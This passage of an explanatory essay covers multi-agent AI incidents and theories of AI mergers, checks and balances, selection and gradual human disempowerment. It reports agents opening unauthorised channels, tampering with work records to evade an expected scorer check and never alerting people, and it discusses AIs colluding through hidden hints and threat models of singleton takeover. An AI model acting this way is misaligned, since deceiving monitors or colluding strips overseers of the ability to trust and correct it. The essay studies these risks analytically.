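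Some agents walked away from the activity, one refused because it judged the activity malicious, and at least once an agent vetoed another's plan. Others hesitated on ethical grounds but rarely changed what they did. Only a few considered alerting a person, and none did. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. As in Anthropic's simulated consultancy, refusals did not stop the project.

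### Why these agents organised

Tomer Simon thinks pressure explains why the OpenAI agents organised more effectively than those on Moltbook. People who lose their usual means of communication in a disaster turn to whatever channel is left and improvise groups, norms and leaders there. The OpenAI agents had a hard task, a restriction that kept them apart and a stake in the result, whereas Moltbook's agents had no task for which they needed one another. He notes that even in the study that found Moltbook hollow, more happened once the agents' instructions changed.

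Pressure alone can't be enough, though. Tomer Simon cites Silo-Bench, a set of tasks in which each agent holds part of the information. Across more than 1,600 runs, agents communicated a lot but often failed to combine what they knew. On the hardest tasks, groups of 50 or more never succeeded.

OpenAI instead says its models had learned to open unauthorised channels as a side effect of training in groups. If so, the incidents reflect one company's training and may not apply to other agents. The two incidents also aren't independent, since the agents in both came from the same developer.

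The incidents are less informative about populations with conflicting goals than their scale suggests. Each agent had its own task, but the tasks were similar, and an answer that helped one agent usually helped the rest. An agent gave up almost nothing by sharing it, so the situation was much more like agreeing on a file name than competing for a server slot. The agents did get in each other's way over resources they couldn't copy, and there the conventions sometimes broke down.

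### A shared belief that was false

Much of the larger group's effort rested on the mistaken belief that a scorer would read the records of the agents' work to check that they had solved the task legitimately. A scorer did exist, but it made no such check, and passing the test did not depend on one. At least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in tampering with their records to evade the expected check, and agents succeeded in tampering with about 7 per cent of the records that the investigators examined.

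The belief came from the agents' reading of the test's documentation. One agent stated it, another agreed, and it spread. The agents gathered some real evidence about the scorer, but none of it was relevant to this belief, so each new agreement added nothing to the original source. Agreement among 1,200 agents was therefore about as much evidence as one agent's opinion, as it would be for a panel of AI judges with perfectly correlated errors.

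Signed messages couldn't have helped, because a signature shows who made a claim, not whether it is true. Tomer Simon suggests that better signatures could even help false claims spread, since agents might be more willing to repeat a claim if they were sure it came from a respected colleague.

He concludes that coordinating well, holding accurate beliefs and respecting the limits of its task are separate achievements for a group. The July agents coordinated well enough to reach results that no single agent could, but they held a false belief and did things nobody had authorised. The three combined differently in Emergence World, where the GPT-5 Mini agents broke almost no laws but couldn't organise their own survival, and the last members of the mixed town cooperated smoothly on a welcome for an agent that didn't exist.

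His account is also limited because he worked from published reports, without access to the agents' full records. The investigators had relied on language models to read most of the material, and they warned that this might have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

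The distinction doesn't depend on those details, and it affects what a company should check. Suppose the accounts agents work together faultlessly to pay a supplier early because they all believe it offers a discount for doing so. The company can test that belief by asking the supplier. But if the agents pay from an account they have no permission to use, asking the supplier won't reveal it, and the agents may know they are breaking the rules.

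## Whether the agents stay separate and whether their order serves people

Rehm and Emergence AI could switch off their agents at any time. Future agents may be far more capable and much harder to stop. They might merge into a singleton, and even if they stayed separate, their order might leave no room for people. No experiment has settled whether either would happen, so the arguments rely on theory and comparisons with evolution, law and economics.

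### Why capable agents might merge

Rivalry uses up resources that agents could put towards their goals. Suppose two AI agents each control half of a large stock of computers, and each uses a fifth of its half to guard against the other. Each then has 40 per cent of the total left for its own goal. If they replaced themselves with one agent that served both goals equally and needed no guards, each goal would get 50 per cent.

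Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a merger plausible. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page on their book's website, they suggest that several AIs might build a single successor to represent their combined goals, or might fuse their minds. The successor could maximise a weighted sum of the original AIs' utilities, which would create a global utility function that no person chose.

They don't claim this will happen, and they call the question of whether one AI will dominate "a hard call". An early breakthrough could also put a single AI in control without any merger. They count any number of copies as one AI if the copies work towards the same end, so by their definition a thousand agents with a single goal would be one AI.

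The main obstacle to a merger is trust. Suppose one of the two agents has a probability q of cheating by making the successor serve only the cheater. The honest agent then gets 50 × (1 − q) per cent on average, which is better than 40 only if q is below 20 per cent. Today's agents could hardly assure each other of that. A neural network contains no list of goals to inspect, and probes still miss some lies. An agent would also have to prove that the program it shows is the one it runs.

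Yudkowsky and Soares expect more capable AIs to find ways to guarantee that they will keep their deals. The AIs might read each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI. That could take a lot of work, but the guarantee would make many new deals possible.

The same tools would also help agents cooperate without merging. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future* by Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, describes software agents that exchange work under instructions both sides can read in advance. But if Wentworth is right, enough such contracts would amount to a shared utility function anyway.

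### A merger between agents that disagree about facts

The founders may also have different beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two parties who build one machine to act for both. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split a cake between them or give all of it to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice thinks the cake has a 90 per cent chance of looking red to the robot and a 10 per cent chance of looking green. Bob believes the opposite.

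| What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Always gives it to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Gives it to Alice if red, to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

The last policy is a bet on the colour, and both owners prefer it to splitting the cake. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't follow it. Such a robot always splits the cake if Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds of the total, and otherwise always gives the whole cake to the same person.

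Critch proved that an efficient machine must keep adjusting the weights. If w_i is party i's starting weight and P_i(o) is the probability that party i gave to the machine's observations o, given its actions, the party's current weight is proportional to

w_i × P_i(o).

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1, so the robot gives the cake to Alice. The robot also has to judge how well an action serves each party using that party's own beliefs. If the parties agree about the facts, the weights never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

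Different beliefs therefore don't rule out a merger, and can even make it more attractive, since each party expects to win the bets. But a merged agent could soon serve only one of its founders. If Alice makes three correct predictions in a row at the same odds, her weight becomes 729 times Bob's. Bob would then have a strong reason to back out. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a follow-up paper, notes that such contracts help only if the parties still honour them once they know who won.

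Bargaining also gives the parties reasons to lie. Alice might exaggerate how well she would do without a deal, or how much the robot's decisions affect her. Critch left this problem open. His theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and that they still disagree.

### Why one agent might not take over

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), contrasts "AI monotheism", in which one AI gains all the power, with "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of AIs compete. He argues that competition needn't end with one winner, using the example of plankton, which compete fiercely for the same sunlight in nearly uniform water without any one species replacing all the others.

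He gives several reasons. An organism with a limited energy budget can't be the best at everything, and each new species creates openings for others. When one species becomes common, others also gain more by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

A simple model shows what the argument requires. Let x be the share of all computing power that one kind of agent controls, and suppose that its monthly growth exceeds that of its rivals by

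10% − 20% × x.

This kind of agent gains computers while it has less than half of them and loses computers when it has more, so its share settles at half. If size is instead an advantage, perhaps because an AI with more computers designs better AIs sooner, the formula could be −10% + 20% × x. A kind of agent with more than half the computers would then keep growing until it had them all. Millidge expects the first pattern because most returns in the real world diminish. The usual account of a sudden takeover depends on the second, because each improvement has to make the next one at least as easy.

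A leader with 40 per cent of the power is stronger than any of six rivals with 10 per cent each, but weaker than all six together. Millidge expects the weaker agents to unite in this case. However, the leader needs to win over only two of them to reach 60 per cent, so the coalition has to offer its members more than the leader does, or trust them to refuse the leader's offer.

Millidge lists conditions under which this kind of cooperation lasts. The agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, ways to stop cheating, memories and reputations, and good communication. Their computing power must also be limited. An agent that can't work out in each case whether it would gain from stealing is better off with a rule against it, but one that can work this out may wait for the right moment to steal. Today's agents have limited computing power, but many are too short-lived to build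 a reputation.

He also concedes that AI systems could combine into much larger units, as single cells once combined into animals. Empires stayed limited in size partly because a pharaoh had to send a general who might rebel, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact. He accepts that nothing would break up a singleton once it existed, so a singleton should become more likely over time. If the chance of an irreversible merger were 1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would be about 63 per cent after one century and 95 per cent after three.

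Distance might limit how far minds can merge, though. A signal takes minutes to cross a mind built around a star and more than four years to reach the nearest other star, so distant parts would have to act alone and might drift from the original goals. Parts of a merged mind might also start to reproduce at its expense, which Millidge compares to cancer.

The two sides therefore disagree most about the period before any singleton. Millidge predicts a long period in which leaders lose their advantages and many kinds of agent survive. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that capable AIs will either fall behind a single winner or cooperate so closely that outsiders cannot benefit from their differences.

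A merger's terms would also matter. Millidge thinks a merged mind would need values that appeal to all its members, because nobody would join a mind devoted to paper clips. A reader disagrees in a comment below the transcript, arguing that an agent that wants staples and has 1 per cent of the bargaining power could gain by joining a mind that cares 99 per cent about paper clips and 1 per cent about staples. If the reader is right, a merged mind's values would reflect its founders' power more than any shared ideal, and people's interests would count only in proportion to their bargaining power.

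### The case for checks and balances

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann want to avoid a singleton. They think civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, because it combines the abilities of many people and institutions, and they note that it has no utility function. *Welcome New Players* attributes both the intelligence and the safety of civilisation to this lack. A framework of simple rules lets members with different aims help each other without having to agree on any one thing.

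Miller and his co-authors think AI systems could keep each other in check much as institutions do under the United States constitution, which is their model. Its framers gave each official no more power than the job needed, set institutions against one another, and accepted slower government in return. They wanted above all to prevent tyranny, and did not try to maximise anyone's welfare. Among AI agents, if each is small compared with the rest, each has an interest in preserving rules that let it benefit from the others' work. As long as agents can get what they want only through voluntary exchange, their goals matter much less.

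They also argue that the race to build a singleton is dangerous even if nobody wins it. A government with nuclear weapons that expects a rival to take control of the world soon would have a reason to attack first, even if it is wrong about the rival.

They appeal to comparative advantage to explain why AIs that do everything better might still trade with people. Suppose an agent can check 100 ledgers or write 1,000 letters in an hour, while a person can check 1 ledger or write 20 letters. Checking a ledger takes the agent as long as writing 10 letters, and the person as long as writing 20. If they trade at 15 letters per ledger, the person can exchange an hour's letters for one and a third checked ledgers instead of checking one, and the agent gets 15 letters in the time it would take to write 10.

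But an hour of the person's work then buys only 48 seconds of the agent's. Comparative advantage guarantees that the person gains from trade, but not that they earn enough to live on. The guarantee also holds only if the agent can't take what the person owns.

*Welcome New Players* acknowledges some of these dangers. It warns that AIs might cooperate better with each other than with people, since they could prove how they would act. It also describes an experiment in which an AI with inside knowledge of bad news about Microsoft was asked whether to invest. The AI replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon, a hint that human readers missed but another AI understood. The scheme also fails if one member grows to nearly the size of the rest of the world.

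### Laws that leave people out

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a working legal order among AIs would help people. AIs might respect each other's property because each could harm the others or trade with them. They would have no such reason to respect the property of people who could do neither.

An AI could rob people and still keep the trust of other AIs, so long as it was reliable towards its equals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a farmer, whom nobody considers a thief for collecting a hen's eggs. People would also struggle to join the AIs' most important agreements, because they couldn't tell an honest design for a shared successor from one that would cheat them.

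Miller and his co-authors reply that people, unlike other animals, can set up the rules before the more powerful party exists. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such rules would last. They imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions, while people carry out the mice's orders. Nobody could say when or how that arrangement would end, but few would expect it to survive.

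The comparison is persuasive if AIs are to people as people are to mice and don't want to keep their promises. It applies much less to agents of roughly human ability, which may be no better than people at merging or cooperating secretly. People might use the period when AIs are at that level to build lasting protections, especially if they also keep many AI systems to narrow tasks with limited aims. But people would be in a weak position if they relied only on AIs to check one another, since a constitution works only while the branches of government find it hard to collude.

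The AIs' own motives could also protect people. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might bargain for a tenth of the universe on our behalf. They think developers are far from that success rate, and that a thousand AIs with a thousand strange goals are no safer than one. Millidge is more hopeful, because language models learn human values from human writing, and AIs aligned to different people would still have much in common. Bargaining may cancel out many of the flaws in the AIs' values if those flaws are independent, but it will preserve them if the AIs share the same flaws, as they share many other errors.

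### A disaster without a culprit

A lasting plural order could also harm people without any AI intending to. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several versions of a story about what he calls the production web:

1. Companies buy software that manages staff and makes business decisions. Those that refuse fall behind.
2. The automated companies trade with each other faster than people can follow, and eventually need nothing from companies outside their network.
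3. People receive a wealth of cheap goods. Competition law looks for harm to consumers, so nobody can make a case against the companies.
4. People realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies and can't stop them.
5. Production uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

In another version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In a third, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules loosen them to compete. All three stories end the same way. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group still gets there even though different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually catch up. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues regardless of who carries out each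 step.

If Critch is right, replacing one harmful AI or company would achieve little, because competition would push another into its place. He wants developers to give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside, and he also wants agreements that reduce the pressure to compete.

A review published with the post questions its assumption that companies always adopt the most efficient option. Large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers may rebel. A deeper objection is that the companies in the story seem to have stopped serving their owners. A loyal AI manager would tell the board where events were heading and, if oxygen ran short, work as hard to secure it for shareholders as to secure electricity for factories. On this view, the disaster comes from ordinary failures to align individual systems.

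The story could still hold despite that objection if loyalty slows a company down. A board might tell its AI manager to stop asking for approval because rivals' managers no longer do. Each manager could then obey its own board while together they did something no board wanted.

How much this matters depends on whether caring for people takes a small share of a company's investment or slows all its decisions. Suppose one company grows by 30 per cent a year, while a rival spends 1 per cent of its investment on people's needs and so grows by 29.7 per cent. After 50 years, the rival is still 89 per cent as large. But if human approval slows every decision so much that the rival grows by only 15 per cent a year, it ends up at 0.2 per cent of the other's size. Companies could probably afford the 1 per cent without any agreement, but requiring human approval that slows them this much would need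 rules that bind all of them.

### Whether selection favours selfish agents

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a related argument from evolution. Natural selection needs only the three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three, because companies customise them differently, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever works.

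Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish agents, meaning those that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. He compares an agent with the rule "never break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught". The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better and never has to do worse. Suppose that 1 per cent of agents start with "don't get caught" and that companies copy them 5 per cent more often than the others in each generation. After about 94 generations, or about three months at one generation a day, these agents make up half the population.

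In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions also fit the breeding of farm animals. Breeders select for docility, and the most successful animals are those that suit their owners. AI development also differs from wild evolution. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, while natural selection mostly works through small random ones. Companies also borrow ideas from each other, so there are no clearly separate lines of descent.

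In the example, people could reverse the trend by finding and withdrawing about 5 per cent of the rule-breaking agents in every generation. But they can select only for traits they can observe, and Hendrycks notes that an agent may spread because it merely appears useful. The reply therefore depends on how well the detectors work.

Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs could become very dangerous if they "go feral", meaning they reproduce and compete without human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry also doubts a separate argument that AIs would seek power because it makes nearly any goal easier to reach. He thinks this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

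The remaining dispute is partly about timing. In April 2026, a team including the biologist Eörs Szathmáry warned in the journal PNAS that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reported. Boudry thought they exaggerated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions against serious or irreversible damage. The team distinguishes "breeder" settings, which people control, from open "ecosystem" settings. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators can't use this distinction until someone defines how to measure when a group of agents has moved from one to the other.

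Millidge starts from the same kind of competition as Hendrycks but reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. He thinks competition created human kindness and friendship, because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't, and could produce something similar among AIs. A reader objected that an agent can cooperate for its own benefit without caring about its partners, and will betray them once cooperation stops benefiting it. Someone who appears to be Millidge conceded in reply that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and that cooperation among AIs need not include people. His argument is therefore compatible with Hendrycks's, since AIs could be generous to each other and selfish towards us.

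### When nobody needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over society even if no AI is selfish or rebellious. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. Companies needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas needed people to spread them. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, people lose a source of influence that never depended on law.

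Humans can lose influence through a series of steps that each make sense to whoever takes them. A company replaces its accounts clerks because the agents make fewer mistakes. The government then gets less income tax from clerks and more tax from the companies that own agents, so it has a stronger reason to listen to those companies. Citizens ask AI advisers how to vote because the advisers know more about policy. Nobody has chosen to reduce human influence, but each change makes the next one easier. Companies that grow rich from automation can use their money to shape laws and public opinion, and the new laws can speed up automation.

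The process differs from Critch's production web mainly in that it runs through politics and culture as well as markets. A similar reply applies here, that AI advisers, if loyal, can warn people early and help them negotiate limits. People would also still own the companies and have the vote, and they could tax the agents' output and share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if these powers weaken before people use them, which is plausible but not inevitable.

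Much depends on whether rights are still respected when nobody needs the people who hold them. Retired people are some evidence that they can be, because in many countries they live well and have considerable political power without doing paid work. But the workers who fund their pensions expect to grow old too, and the officials and soldiers who uphold the law have parents they want looked after. AI agents that did all the work and enforced all the laws would have neither of these reasons to keep supporting people.
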